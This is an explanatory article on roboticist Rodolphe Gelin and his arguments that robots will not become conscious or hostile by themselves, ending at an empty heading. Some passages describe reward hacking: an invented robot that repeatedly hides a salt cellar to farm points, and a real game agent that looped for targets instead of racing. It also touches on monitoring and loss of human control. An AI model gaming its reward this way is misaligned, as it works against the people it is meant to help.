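# Rodolphe Gelin on superintelligent AI and the fear of a robot takeover

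## Who is Rodolphe Gelin, and which fears about robots were they answering?

Rodolphe Gelin (born 1965) is a French roboticist who directed research at Aldebaran, the maker of the humanoid robots Nao and Pepper, and joined the carmaker Renault in 2019 as an expert in artificial intelligence. Gelin has also written short books for general readers and spoken to journalists and the public about what people hope and fear from robots. The fears range from lost jobs to a robot takeover, in which machines escape human control and rule or destroy humanity.

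### Career

Gelin earned an engineering diploma in 1988 from the École des Ponts et Chaussées, the French civil engineering school, and a postgraduate degree in artificial intelligence from the University of Paris VI, according to Goldsmiths' short biography, *Research Director, Aldebaran*. Gelin then spent about twenty years at the CEA, the French atomic energy commission. There, Gelin worked on the control of mobile robots for industry and medical rehabilitation, according to *Rodolphe Gelin*, a profile in the French AI magazine ActuIA. Gelin also ran teams in robotics, virtual reality and cognitive science.

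The sources disagree slightly about when Gelin moved to Aldebaran. Goldsmiths gives December 2008, while ActuIA and *Rodolphe Gelin*, a profile from the Indian university UPES, give 2009. They also differ on when he was promoted to chief scientist. The Disruptory's *An Interview with Aldebaran Chief Scientific Officer Rodolphe Gelin* (2016) gives the end of 2015, and ActuIA gives 2016. A difference of a few weeks would explain both gaps.

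Gelin's main project at Aldebaran was Romeo, a human-sized humanoid robot to assist elderly people. Bruno Maisonnier, the company's founder, explained why it was needed to a French air force newsletter, in Epidosis' *La robotique, le futur fleuron du savoir-faire technologique français* (2014). Nao's small size made it cute, but it could not open a door or climb stairs. A bigger and stronger robot could give physical help, but its strength also raised safety questions, and in 2014 Romeo was still only for research laboratories. The first Romeo project ran from 2009 to 2012 with 12 partners and a budget of €10 million. A second began in 2013, with €20 million over four years. It had 14 partners according to The Disruptory and 18 according to Goldsmiths.

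Nao and Pepper are social robots, designed to talk and interact with people. Dolbeau-Bandin (2018) explains in *Rodolphe Gelin, Olivier Guilhem, Le robot est-il l'avenir de l'homme ?*, a review of one of Gelin's books, that such a robot expresses emotional states through its face, gestures, posture or words and prompts emotions in the people around it, but only simulates its own.

At Renault, Gelin has worked on deep learning for autonomous and connected vehicles and, according to UPES, leads the activity on trustworthy AI. A bibliography, *Rodolphe Gelin*, lists later publications on this subject, including a 2022 paper on safety approaches in Confiance.ai and a 2023 paper on deploying reliable AI in industry. ActuIA notes that Renault takes part in Confiance.ai, a programme for reliable and secure AI. In September 2024 Gelin was on a conference panel about trusted AI, still as Renault's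 "Expert AI and Robotics", according to Artefact's speaker page, *Rodolphe Gelin* (2024).

Gelin worked for Aldebaran, which sold robots, and then for a company that sells cars. Maisonnier expected that the world would one day produce about a hundred million companion robots a year, and wanted Aldebaran's to be cute enough that even people wary of technology would have one at home. Pepper was to go on sale to Japanese consumers in early 2015 for about US$1,900, according to Robohub's *On Pepper, Aldebaran and emotional robotics* (2014). People who are afraid of robots are unlikely to buy one, so the company had a commercial reason to calm them. This is a reason to be careful with Gelin's reports about customers, but it matters much less for arguments about how the machines work, because anyone can check those.

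### The books

In their probable order, the books that Gelin wrote for a general audience on robots and AI are these:

- *Robot, ami ou ennemi ?* ("Robot, friend or enemy?") introduces robots through the question in its title. Its first date is uncertain. A listener's write-up of one of Gelin's talks, by Fresnel (2017), in *Le robot, ami de l'homme ?*, gives February 2015, but that may be the date of a reissue under the next title on this list.
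- Gelin's *Le robot, meilleur ami de l'homme ?* (2015) ("The robot, man's best friend?") describes, in 127 pages, what robots could do at the time. Everyone seems to know what the technology will be in several decades, the publisher's blurb remarks, and hardly anyone knows what it is today.
- Gelin and Guilhem's *Le robot est-il l'avenir de l'homme ?* (2016) ("Is the robot the future of man?") asks whether robots will ruin social relations or full employment, whether their intelligence can still grow, and whether the law should make more room for them. Olivier Guilhem, the co-author, is a lawyer who was then Aldebaran's legal director.
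- Gelin's *Les robots* (2017) is an illustrated children's book about Antoine, a boy in a wheelchair after a skateboard accident, whom a team of robots helps and entertains at home.
- Gelin and Guilhem's *L'intelligence artificielle, avec ou contre nous ?* (2020) ("Artificial intelligence, with us or against us?") argues first for AI and then against it.

Quoting the 2020 book requires some care because, according to the publisher's description, Gelin and Guilhem adopt diametrically opposed views in its two halves. The "white book" of AI starts on page 4 and the "black book" on page 154, so the halves are almost equal in length. AI is a promise of better days in one and the beginning of the end of humanity in the other. Readers can then form their own opinion, "perhaps grey".

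It is unclear who wrote which half. The table of contents gives no author for either, and the publisher credits both to "the authors". Neither the contents page nor the publisher's description supports attributing the white book to the engineer and the black one to the lawyer. Each half argues one side and is credited to both writers, so a passage from either counts as Gelin's own conviction only if he said the same elsewhere. Even so, the black book's chapter on free will puts little emphasis on a robot takeover. It opens with the concession that AI will probably never have a hostile will of its own, then turns to manipulation.

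### The debate of 2014 to 2017

Three of these books came out during a public argument about superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published his book *Superintelligence* in 2014. In December of that year, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. He argued that such a machine would redesign itself at an ever faster rate, and that humans, who evolve slowly, could not compete. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter on the benefits and pitfalls of AI.

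Some of this worry already existed inside Aldebaran. In April 2014, months before Hawking spoke, the interviewers from Epidosis asked Maisonnier about the film *I, Robot* and the risk to public liberties. Maisonnier replied that the threats would be quite real, first giving the examples of hackers taking over a robot or stealing personal data. Maisonnier then added that, if computer chips kept improving at their usual pace, extremely powerful machines would within fifteen years be able to learn by themselves and create technologies beyond human reach. Maisonnier also offered the familiar reassurance that every great invention frightens people at first, that electricity killed many people but nobody gave it up, and that humanity gains enormously on balance. Maisonnier wanted companies to act responsibly from the start, and said that Aldebaran had a code of ethics and worked with lawyers and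 ethics committees.

The French parliament took a firmer line. On 14 March 2017 its office for science and technology unanimously adopted *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* ("For a controlled, useful and demystified artificial intelligence"), a report by the deputy de Ganay and the senator Gillot. In the official summary, they noted that 700 researchers and entrepreneurs had signed the letter of January 2015, and found it striking that no serious argument supported its warning about a malicious turn in AI. They said the alarm had nonetheless fed irrational fears. They wrote that superintelligence was not a risk in the short or medium term, that predicting otherwise was fantasy, and that the reality of the threat in the long term was "not certain". Their recommendations included avoiding overly strict legal limits on research and staying vigilant about alarmist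 uses of the idea of AI.

That verdict is harsh on the letter. Its signatories asked for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, so that they do what people want. They did not predict that AI would be malicious. A longer paper on research priorities accompanied the letter. Bostrom makes the argument behind the worry at length in his book, and the danger he describes does not depend on malice either. De Ganay and Gillot's summary contains a judgement that the danger is remote, but no reply to that argument.

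Gelin and Guilhem seem to have been milder about the letter's publishers. According to Dolbeau-Bandin, the fourth chapter of their 2016 book covers pro-technology, anti-technology and moderate schools of thought, and places the Future of Life Institute among the moderates, as a group that reflects on the economic, legal and ethical consequences of AI. The same chapter presents the idea that robots could repair and improve themselves, which is close to what Hawking had in mind, as an offshoot of transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology.

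The book's fifth chapter, on cultural obstacles to robots, has a longer list of fears: lost jobs, the decay of social relations, the exploitation of personal data, and robots that manipulate their users. Takeover was one of several worries Gelin had to answer, and most of the others concerned machines that already existed or soon would.

### Science fiction as the source of the fears

According to the blurb of Gelin's 2015 book, the more dramatic fears arise because science fiction has fed people, or force-fed them, robots that may be kind or threatening but are always at least as intelligent as humans. The blurb describes a robot as jointed metal and plastic parts, with motors and sensors connected to a computer, and presents it as odd to ask whether such hardware is a friend or an enemy.

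In a review of the book Gelin and Guilhem published the following year, Dolbeau-Bandin complains that they do not refer enough to the images of robots in Western science-fiction literature and cinema, although those images have a major effect on whether people accept social robots. But Dolbeau-Bandin also notes that their first chapter goes back to the Golem of Jewish legend, the statue Galatea, Vaucanson's mechanical duck and the Czech writer Karel Čapek, who introduced the word "robot" in 1920. They also write about the "dramatic" imagery associated with robots.

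The gap matters because the book aims to calm its readers. If their fears come from films, a chapter on factory jobs or the legal status of drones will not ease them. But the origin of a fear does not settle whether it is justified. Many of the people who signed the 2015 letter were AI researchers, and the fact that robot uprisings are a stock film plot does not explain why they signed.

### What happened when people met a robot

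By the spring of 2016, Aldebaran had tried out Pepper in Carrefour supermarkets and in stations of the SNCF, the French national railway. When The Disruptory asked Gelin that May what the company had learned from its customers, he said that people worried a little at first, for instance about unemployment or physical contact, but that the current state of robotics then reassured them. He said they had been afraid of a robot that was too intelligent, but asked for more intelligence after the encounter.

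A demonstration from January 2017 suggests what reassured them. Gelin brought Nao to a talk at a Protestant parish in Paris, part of a series on transhumanism, and explained how the robot learns to play cup-and-ball. It uses machine learning, in which engineers adjust a program to data or rewards instead of writing each rule by hand. Nao has a basic program for its movements, but nobody gives it the winning swing. In Fresnel's telling, it fails a hundred times, succeeds on the hundred and first attempt, and can then repeat the success indefinitely. But if it changes position or moves elsewhere, it has to learn the game again. Fresnel also reports a joke from the talk that robots had created more jobs than they had destroyed, at least until 2080, because a robot still needed two people beside it to work properly.

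Gelin's observation is plausible, because someone who expects a film robot and meets Pepper has good reason to relax. It suggests that many people overestimated the robots of 2016. But it is weak evidence of public opinion, since Gelin gave no numbers and described no survey, and shoppers who walk up to a robot may be less afraid than those who avoid it. It also doesn't show whether more capable machines would be safe, because the visitors were reassured by Pepper's limits and then asked for a robot with fewer limits.

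Other French specialists disagreed about how to interpret such encounters. In a podcast debate, April's *Le robot, mon ami ?* (2018), the computer scientist Laurence Devillers argued, much as Gelin did, that the machines of the day could do very little and that people urgently needed to try them to forget their fear. (The transcript is dated July 2018, but the speakers discuss the Covid lockdown, so the debate must be from 2020.) The psychiatrist Serge Tisseron had noticed almost the same behaviour as Gelin but was less comfortable with it. People ask a talking machine trick questions, discover that it is not very clever, and look forward to a cleverer next model. Tisseron saw this as part of a wider readiness to credit machines that look at us and talk to us with far more ability than they have, which he thought made the human being the weak link in the relationship.

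## Why does Gelin think a robot will not become conscious or hostile by itself?

Gelin's argument is that a robot has only what people put into it. He gave the fullest version in August 2016, in an interview for the technology site Gigaom. Reese (2016), in *Gigaom Talks with Rodolphe Gelin about Robotics*, asked whether robots would eventually have so much computing power that they became conscious. Gelin answered in one paragraph, which breaks down into these steps:

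1. More computing power does not produce consciousness. A machine that plays chess will not become conscious, however powerful its computer is.
2. A robot does what people have programmed it to do.
3. A computer could therefore become conscious only if a human being programmed it to, "in one way or another".
4. Something that looks like consciousness might appear at random. That would be a glitch, and the software designer should detect and correct it if he is unhappy with the robot's behaviour.
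5. A developer who wants to give a robot consciousness probably can.
6. It is unclear what purpose this would have. It might give the robot a moral sense, but people may not want a machine to judge the morality of what they do.

Gelin concluded that consciousness is "just a question of design". He denied only that it would arise by itself as computers got faster, not that it was possible. The fifth step of his argument is quite a bold claim, since scientists still disagree about why humans are conscious.

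### From consciousness to hostility

The argument also extends to hostile robots, though Reese did not ask about them and Gelin did not bring them up. If a robot has only what people put into it, it will not want to harm anyone unless somebody gives it that aim.

The closest published statement of this view is in the 2020 book, where Gelin and Guilhem write that AI will "sans doute jamais" have a will of its own that is hostile to humans. In modern French, *sans doute* usually means "probably" rather than "without doubt", so this forecast leaves some room for error. They give no reason for it at that point. Their verb, *doter* (to endow), fits the idea that a maker would have to supply a will, and they go on to warn that the aims of an AI's creators may themselves be harmful.

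Laurence Devillers, the computer scientist who took part in the 2020 podcast debate, relied on the same premise. In April's transcript, she argues that the intelligence in these machines comes from the humans who made them, and that a machine will never become creative or give itself functions an engineer had not planned. At most, she says, it might collect extra data, which could make it worse because it cannot judge how good the data are. The psychiatrist Serge Tisseron, who disagreed with Devillers about how easily machines mislead people, agreed with her here. He said that a machine, unlike living things, has no goals of its own because there is a programmer behind it.

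So Gelin was not alone among French specialists in holding this premise. Devillers has since sounded more worried, warning in December 2026 that "without guardrails, we are heading for major risks", according to Jourdin (2026), in *« Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs »*. She may still accept the premise, since a person can believe that machines do only what people plan and still fear those plans.

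### Written rules and learned behaviour

Every computer carries out its program. Whether that lets anyone predict what the computer will do depends on where the program came from.

The traditional method is to break a task down into elementary steps. Fleuret (2024), in *Intelligence Artificielle, entre promesses et enjeux*, illustrates it with a few lines of code that split 15,345 into its prime factors. The program tries 2, then 3, then 4 and so on. Whenever a number divides exactly, the program prints it, does the division and starts again with the result. It prints 3, 3, 5, 11 and 31. Fleuret notes that early AI programs for medicine, strategy games and computer vision worked the same way. A book review in La Vie des idées (2026) explains that engineers using this older approach translated a solution humans had already worked out into formal rules, and that the machine stayed transparent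 because each step matched an instruction someone could point to.

In machine learning, an automatic procedure shapes the program instead. In a modern neural network, the result is an enormous set of numbers that nobody chose individually. Fleuret writes in a heading that AI "programs itself", and the quotation marks are his.

Gelin knew that robots can learn. According to Dolbeau-Bandin, the introduction to the book he and Guilhem published in 2016 says a robot is unique because it can do many tasks, interact, decide for itself and learn. Five months after the Gigaom interview, Gelin explained to the parish audience in Paris how Nao learns cup-and-ball. Fresnel's summary of that talk describes the behaviour of modern robots as "evolving attitudes" that come from self-learning. Dolbeau-Bandin uses almost the same words about the book. Either the reviewer borrowed from Fresnel or both drew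 on the book, so the two accounts are not independent. Although the lecture series was about transhumanism, Fresnel's summary includes no remarks by Gelin on consciousness or hostile machines. It isn't a transcript, so he may have discussed them.

The talk includes a good example of a rule that people chose deliberately. When someone asks Nao to look for a lost salt cellar, the robot puts it where the person can see it and pick it up themselves, instead of handing it over. The designers made Nao behave this way because they wanted to assist people without doing everything for them.

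Suppose engineers wanted Nao to learn this task from rewards. (This example and its numbers are invented.) They give the program 10 points each time the salt comes into the person's view and take off 1 point for every ten seconds the robot spends moving. The robot starts by trying movements more or less at random. After each attempt, the learning procedure adjusts the program so that movements that led to a high score become more likely.

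Finding the salt and putting it down takes a minute, so a robot that does this and then stops earns 10 − 6 = 4 points. But in one attempt the robot happens to pick the salt up again, hold it out of sight and put it back. This takes twenty seconds and earns another 10 − 2 = 8 points. A robot that does this ten times finishes with 84 points instead of 4, so training will favour a robot that keeps taking the salt away from the person it is meant to help.

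Nobody wanted the salt taken away or wrote a rule for it. The computer made no error, because it raised the score as the procedure required. The robot also has no feelings, including ill will toward the person. This is one reason why AI-risk advocates, who argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe by escaping human control, do not think the danger depends on consciousness.

This happens in practice as well. In December 2016, four months after Gelin's interview, the AI company OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing video game, which awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program never finished the race. It circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored about 20% more than human players.

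Useful abilities can also arise unplanned, which is a problem for Devillers' claim about functions. In May 2020, shortly before the podcast debate, OpenAI's researchers reported that GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text, had learned to do sums, although nobody had written an adding routine for it. After seeing a few examples, it got all its two-digit additions right and about 80% of its three-digit ones. Smaller versions trained the same way did much worse.

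That last result also makes Gelin's remark about computing power less reassuring than it was when people wrote chess programs by hand. He was probably right that a chess machine with a faster processor is still just a chess machine. But a learning system is less predictable, because more computing power during training can give it skills that a smaller system lacks. This does not show that consciousness is one of those skills.

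### Finding and correcting a glitch

Gelin accepted that a robot might behave in unexpected ways, and said the designer should detect and correct this behavior. This works well for the salt robot, because anyone at the table would notice the problem within a minute, and the engineers could award points only for the first time the salt appears.

A fault is harder to correct when it is rare or appears only in certain conditions. If Fleuret's factoring program printed a wrong number, a programmer could find the faulty line in the code, but a neural network has no such line. Its engineers can watch what it does, change the rewards or the examples and retrain it, but retraining alters a great many numbers at once and may have side effects.

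Another option is to study what the numbers inside a neural network are doing, which is the aim of interpretability research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a team for this. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reported that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team was moving away from that goal towards safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. The team had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases monitors for deployed models on these tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

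Designers can detect some unwanted behaviour, and their tools are improving, but they cannot inspect a large model and confirm that it contains nothing unwanted. Gelin's "should" is reasonable as a statement of the designer's duty, but it does not show that the designer will succeed.

Testing also has limits, as two of Gelin's examples show. Nao's cup-and-ball skill failed after a change of position, so doing well in one place did not guarantee doing well in another. In May 2016, Gelin told The Disruptory that Aldebaran had never imagined Nao helping to teach children with autism; specialists in that kind of teaching had the idea and tested it. He concluded that a manufacturer cannot think of every use for its product, which would mean it can't test every use either.

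Consciousness that arose by accident would be even harder to detect. Gelin imagines a designer who notices odd behaviour and dislikes it, but behaviour is poor evidence of whether a machine is conscious. A machine might have experiences that don't affect what it does, and a language model can talk fluently about having feelings because it has learned from text by people who have them. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, propose checking whether a system processes information in ways that scientific theories of consciousness treat as important. This gives a designer something to look for, though the method is only as good as the theories.

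### Is consciousness a question of design?

The theories differ on what a designer would have to build, and some imply that a programmer could not build it.

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene developed, is the most favourable to Gelin. The brain has many specialised processes that work without consciousness. On this theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, so that memory, speech and planning can all use it at once. Consciousness therefore depends on how information flows, and a computer could in principle have the same arrangement. Consciousness would then depend on design, much as Gelin said. But a network might also develop such an arrangement during training because it helped with the task, without anyone designing it.

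Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, by contrast, ties consciousness to how the physical parts of a system affect one another. Under this theory, an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness, even if it perfectly simulated a human brain. If the theory is right, no program could make Nao conscious, and an engineer would need to build a different kind of hardware.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness probably depends on our nature as living organisms, which have to regulate their bodies to stay alive. Seth therefore thinks AI on its current path is unlikely to be conscious, though systems that became more like brains or living things would be better candidates.

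The biological argument has critics. Soffer (2026), in *L'intelligence artificielle pourrait-elle être consciente?*, reports on an article by Ulysse Klatzmann of the University of Montreal and Adrien Doerig of the Free University of Berlin. They ask what we can learn from biology about whether today's AI systems are conscious, but do not try to settle the question. In Soffer's summary, biology may not hold the answer. One difficulty is that every creature we confidently call conscious is alive and has a brain made of cells, so observing these creatures cannot by itself show which of their features are essential to consciousness and which merely come with being an animal.

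Gelin's first step holds up under these theories, since none of them implies that raw computing power is enough for consciousness. His most optimistic engineering claim, that a developer could probably build a conscious robot, has the least support of any in the interview. It is plausible on the workspace theory, false for ordinary computers on Tononi's, and doubtful on Seth's, and nobody knows which theory is right.

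### What would be the purpose?

When Gelin asked why anyone would want a conscious robot, the only purpose he considered was to give it a moral sense. This is odd in English, because a creature can feel pain without views on right and wrong. It makes more sense in French, where *conscience* means both consciousness and moral conscience. Soffer lists moral conscience among the meanings that need to be separated before discussing conscious AI. Gelin may have had both in mind. If so, he objects to a robot that judges its owner, and his objection does not apply to a robot that merely has experiences.

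Some researchers were working on something close to what Gelin thought nobody had much reason to build. Devillers said in 2020 that she knew of people trying to model a kind of pain and pleasure in a robot, by having it keep its internal state in balance as a living body does, so that it would have intentions. She did not think machines of the time could feel anything.

### Human choices behind a learned behaviour

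Gelin has a good reply to the examples of learned behaviour, which is that people still choose the rewards, the data and the use of the machine. Nao practised cup-and-ball because someone gave it the toy and set it to practise. His phrase "in one way or another" may well cover this kind of indirect programming. According to Dolbeau-Bandin, the 2016 book takes a similar position on the law. It holds that a robot cannot be liable for an accident because its acts have a human origin, and that manufacturers, sellers, buyers and users need to think about their responsibilities together.

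This is convincing as a view about responsibility, since the company that sold the salt robot chose the points system and could hardly blame the robot. It is much weaker as a prediction, because the engineers who chose the points did not foresee what the robot would do to earn them. If "programmed" includes training, robots do only what people have programmed them to do, but they may still have traits that nobody intended. If it means writing the rules by hand, robots would have only intended traits, but Nao's cup-and-ball playing was not programmed that way.

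## Which dangers of AI and robots does Gelin take more seriously?

Most of Gelin's books and talks focus on dangers that come from what people do with machines and what they believe about them, though he has not given these dangers equal weight. His 2020 book with Guilhem has a whole chapter on manipulation. He has treated emotional attachment as something for designers to handle, and he has mostly tried to reassure people about jobs.

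### Manipulation and misuse

The chapter on free will is deliberately one-sided because it belongs to the half of the book that argues against AI. In it, Gelin and Guilhem concede that AI will probably never have a hostile will, but write that it is already a terribly effective tool for limiting our freedom to think and act. They argue that people restrict their own freedom a little more with every interaction on social networks, like an explorer in quicksand who sinks further by trying to get out.

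Their first example is the filter bubble, a term from a 2011 book by the activist and entrepreneur Eli Pariser. People tend to seek out others like themselves. An algorithm can exploit this by recording which pages someone visits, which friends they have online and which photographs they like, then showing them similar content. A hunter, for instance, never hears from a group that campaigns to protect rabbits. Gelin and Guilhem combine this with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on group polarization, the tendency of a group to adopt more radical positions than its members hold individually. People in a filter bubble mostly encounter others who agree with them, and together they become more radical.

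This can happen without anyone intending it. The company only wants attention, which it can sell to advertisers. Gelin and Guilhem write that the AI fulfils its mission by presenting a reality that captivates its target, and a world of allies and enemies is easier to grasp than the real one.

Experimental evidence for the filter bubble is mixed. Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut like-minded content by roughly a third in the feeds of about 23,000 American users during the 2020 election campaign. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, moved hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 users of X. After ten days, users who saw fewer of these posts felt about two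 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. So ranking does influence people, but hostility may matter more than the lack of opposing views that worried Gelin and Guilhem.

Gelin and Guilhem then discuss nudges, which use people's mental biases to change their behaviour without forcing them. An app might award points to keep someone online longer, or a rental site might use the threat of a bad rating to get renters to leave a flat in good condition. They say that AI finds the right person for a message, and the nudge adapts the message so that this person acts on it. They add that these methods are fairly opaque and that nobody really evaluates them.

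They find this most worrying in politics. They cite an Oxford Internet Institute count in which the number of countries hit by disinformation campaigns rose from 28 in 2017 to 70 in 2019. They also write that the British company Cambridge Analytica influenced many voters with targeting tools in the 2016 Brexit referendum and US presidential election. This claim goes further than the evidence. The company had a commercial incentive to exaggerate its influence, and Britain's data protection regulator concluded in October 2020 that its methods were largely well-known ones and that it had played no part in the referendum campaign beyond some early inquiries.

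Gelin and Guilhem had better grounds for predicting that AI would make influence campaigns cheaper and help them cross barriers of language and culture. Language models can now argue with voters directly. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual added much less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A smaller experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025), reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found that using personal details helped more, so the value of targeting is still in dispute. But a campaign may not need a profile of each voter if it can afford to have a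 well-trained model debate all of them.

The chapter's clearest case of misuse is a theft in March 2019, when fraudsters cloned the voice of the head of a German energy group and persuaded the chief executive of its British subsidiary to pay them almost €220,000. The group's insurer, Euler Hermes, later described the call to *The Wall Street Journal*. The caller told the executive to send the money to a Hungarian supplier within the hour. The executive recognised the boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice, and paid. When the fraudsters rang again for a second payment, the executive noticed that the promised reimbursement had not arrived and that the call came from an Austrian number, and refused.

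The fraud worked because recognising a voice had always been a reasonable way to check who was calling, though it no longer is. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners took a cloned voice and the real one for the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The executive could have checked without relying on the voice by hanging up and ringing the boss back on a known number.

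Autonomous weapons get much less attention, although they could choose whom to kill. Gelin and Guilhem list them alongside programs that predict a person's sexual orientation, as examples of AI whose purpose is itself harmful, and then move on because their subject is free will.

### Jobs

The 2016 book's reply to the fear of unemployment, as Dolbeau-Bandin summarises it, is that robots in factories create a need for staff who are increasingly skilled in programming. Gelin made a similar argument at the parish in Paris in January 2017, where he presented robots as assistants that do not replace people. One of his examples does not quite support this, because the unions protected the jobs and the robot's abilities had little to do with it. The French railway had bought a Nao to inform passengers around its stations, but according to Fresnel, agreements with the unions limited it to information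 that the regular staff could not provide.

The argument about skills is also compatible with large job losses. A factory with 100 workers, five of them programmers, could buy robots, keep 45 of the other workers and hire ten more programmers. It would then need three times as many skilled staff but 40 fewer workers overall.

Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, followed French manufacturers that bought robots between 2010 and 2015. These firms added jobs overall, while production workers became a smaller share of their staff, much as Gelin and Guilhem's argument would suggest. But they grew at the expense of competitors without robots, which cut so many jobs that total employment fell. A robot maker who visits customers will therefore mostly see the factories that are hiring, and not the competitors that are cutting jobs.

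In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to generative AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

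Something other than AI could have caused the gap, such as a slump in the technology industry. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that the pattern held when he removed the whole industry from the data, and also when he separated out the effects of remote work. By April 2026 the gap had been growing by roughly half a percentage point a month. This makes a temporary slump a less likely explanation, but it does not prove that AI is responsible.

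The French evidence is broadly similar. The French Treasury sees an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers, but its *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect. AI can replace workers, but it can also make them more productive and so increase the demand for labour. Companies also sometimes blame AI for redundancies they made for other reasons. Genre and Parpais report that firms in a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 companies in early 2026 expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

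Gelin and Guilhem were right that automation would not empty the workplace within a decade. But their advice to acquire skills is harder to follow now, because people usually acquire them in the junior jobs where employment has lagged.

At Renault, Gelin has continued to present AI as something that helps workers. In Renault Group's undated article *Artificial intelligence, here to help?*, he calls AI "not a revolution but an evolution" and says his teams start from the needs of people on the ground before looking for a technical solution. His colleague Anthony Vouillon gives an example from the production line, where an operator used to check that a car's left and right tyres matched. AI now compares photographs of the tyres and raises an alarm if they differ, and the operator spends 80% of the time correcting faults instead of finding them. Vouillon does not say whether the line still needs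 as many operators.

### Attachment and over-trust

A machine that works exactly as intended can also harm people if they believe it cares about them. In a 2012 debate with the sociologist Gérard Dubey, Gelin remarked that Nao's gestures lead people to imagine its inner life. The robot only has to turn its head or raise an arm at the right moment for people to read curiosity or affection into the movement.

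Dolbeau-Bandin develops the point in the review of the 2016 book, warning that as social robots get better at simulating emotions, people will come to believe that the robots love them back. The passage also draws on Devillers and Tisseron, so it is hard to tell how much of the warning is Gelin and Guilhem's own. The danger described is a form of over-trust, which means relying on a machine more than is warranted or crediting it with feelings and abilities it doesn't have.

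Aldebaran, by then called SoftBank Robotics, tried to limit this through design. Gelin told Reese in August 2016 that the company strongly believed "robots should look like robots". Its machines had a human-like figure, but no imitation skin or eyes. At the parish talk he gave ethical reasons for avoiding a lifelike face. Nao's behaviour also had limits. When someone familiar was happy, it flashed the lights in its eyes instead of saying that it was happy too. When the person seemed sad, it suggested talking to a big sister who always gave good advice, rather than continuing to ask what was wrong. This design is thoughtful because it uses the person's trust in the robot to send them back to a human being.

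But in the same answer to Reese, Gelin said the company also wanted its robots to be approachable and to make people feel comfortable and happy. He told UP' Magazine that Aldebaran had chosen to build a robot that was "more a companion than a servant". In a scene from the parish talk, a family visits a grandmother on her birthday. The parents kiss her, while the children rush to Nao with their coats still on, tell it about their latest feelings and ask it how their grandmother is, although she is in the room. Gelin's point was that engineers can program a robot's relations with other people.

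People can become attached to a robot even when it looks like a robot. Nao's plain plastic face stops them from mistaking it for a human, but they can still think that it is fond of them. If anything, its childlike size and round face make this easier.

Serge Tisseron, the psychiatrist who later took part in the 2020 podcast debate, criticised Gelin's employer, SoftBank, for claiming that Pepper was a robot with a heart. In an interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin from about 2015, he said Pepper had no more heart than a washing machine, and that its simulated affection was meant to reassure people and invite them to buy it. He pointed out that 22 million people in France lived alone, and said companion robots that told them what they wanted to hear could sell very well, while sending the most intimate details of their lives to the manufacturer. Tisseron praised the use of robots in surgery,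 hospitals and care homes, but he did not expect the problems of surveillance and manipulation to solve themselves, and wanted a broad public debate.

Some roboticists were just as impatient with talk of robots having feelings. Laumond (2016), in *Qu'en est-il vraiment des robots ?*, called it an imposture to let people think that robots could have empathy, and complained that some technology professionals encouraged the idea by being ambiguous about it. Gelin's statements were more careful than SoftBank's slogan, but he worked for the company that used it.

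Gelin has compared the robot to a walking stick, which people carried for elegance before they needed it. The comparison makes sense for a company that hoped to help the elderly. A person who buys a robot for fun at 60 may feel less ashamed to depend on one at 80. It also fits the demand in Tisseron's *Le robot doit rester un outil comme un autre* (2018) that a robot should remain a tool like any other. But unlike a walking stick, a robot can send data to its manufacturer, and its owner may confide in it. An owner who gets used to a robot early also has more years to become attached to it.

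In May 2016 Gelin told The Disruptory that his company was about to test some of this by having robots spend several days with elderly people, who would have time to learn what a robot could and could not do. This is a sensible way to correct exaggerated ideas about a robot's abilities. It is less clear whether it would also limit people's affection for the robot, since affection tends to grow with time spent together.

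The machines that people now confide in are mostly chatbots, which have no body. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to a text or voice chatbot and a type of conversation for four weeks. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, whatever their assignment. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so the study cannot show whether heavier use caused the loneliness or resulted from it.

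Even so, the study suggests that Gelin was right to worry about attachment but wrong to look for a solution in a robot's appearance. A rule that robots should look like robots would not prevent attachment to a voice on a telephone or words on a screen. A chatbot could quite easily send a sad person to a sister, as Nao does, if its maker were willing to have people talk to it less.

### Who is responsible when a machine causes harm?

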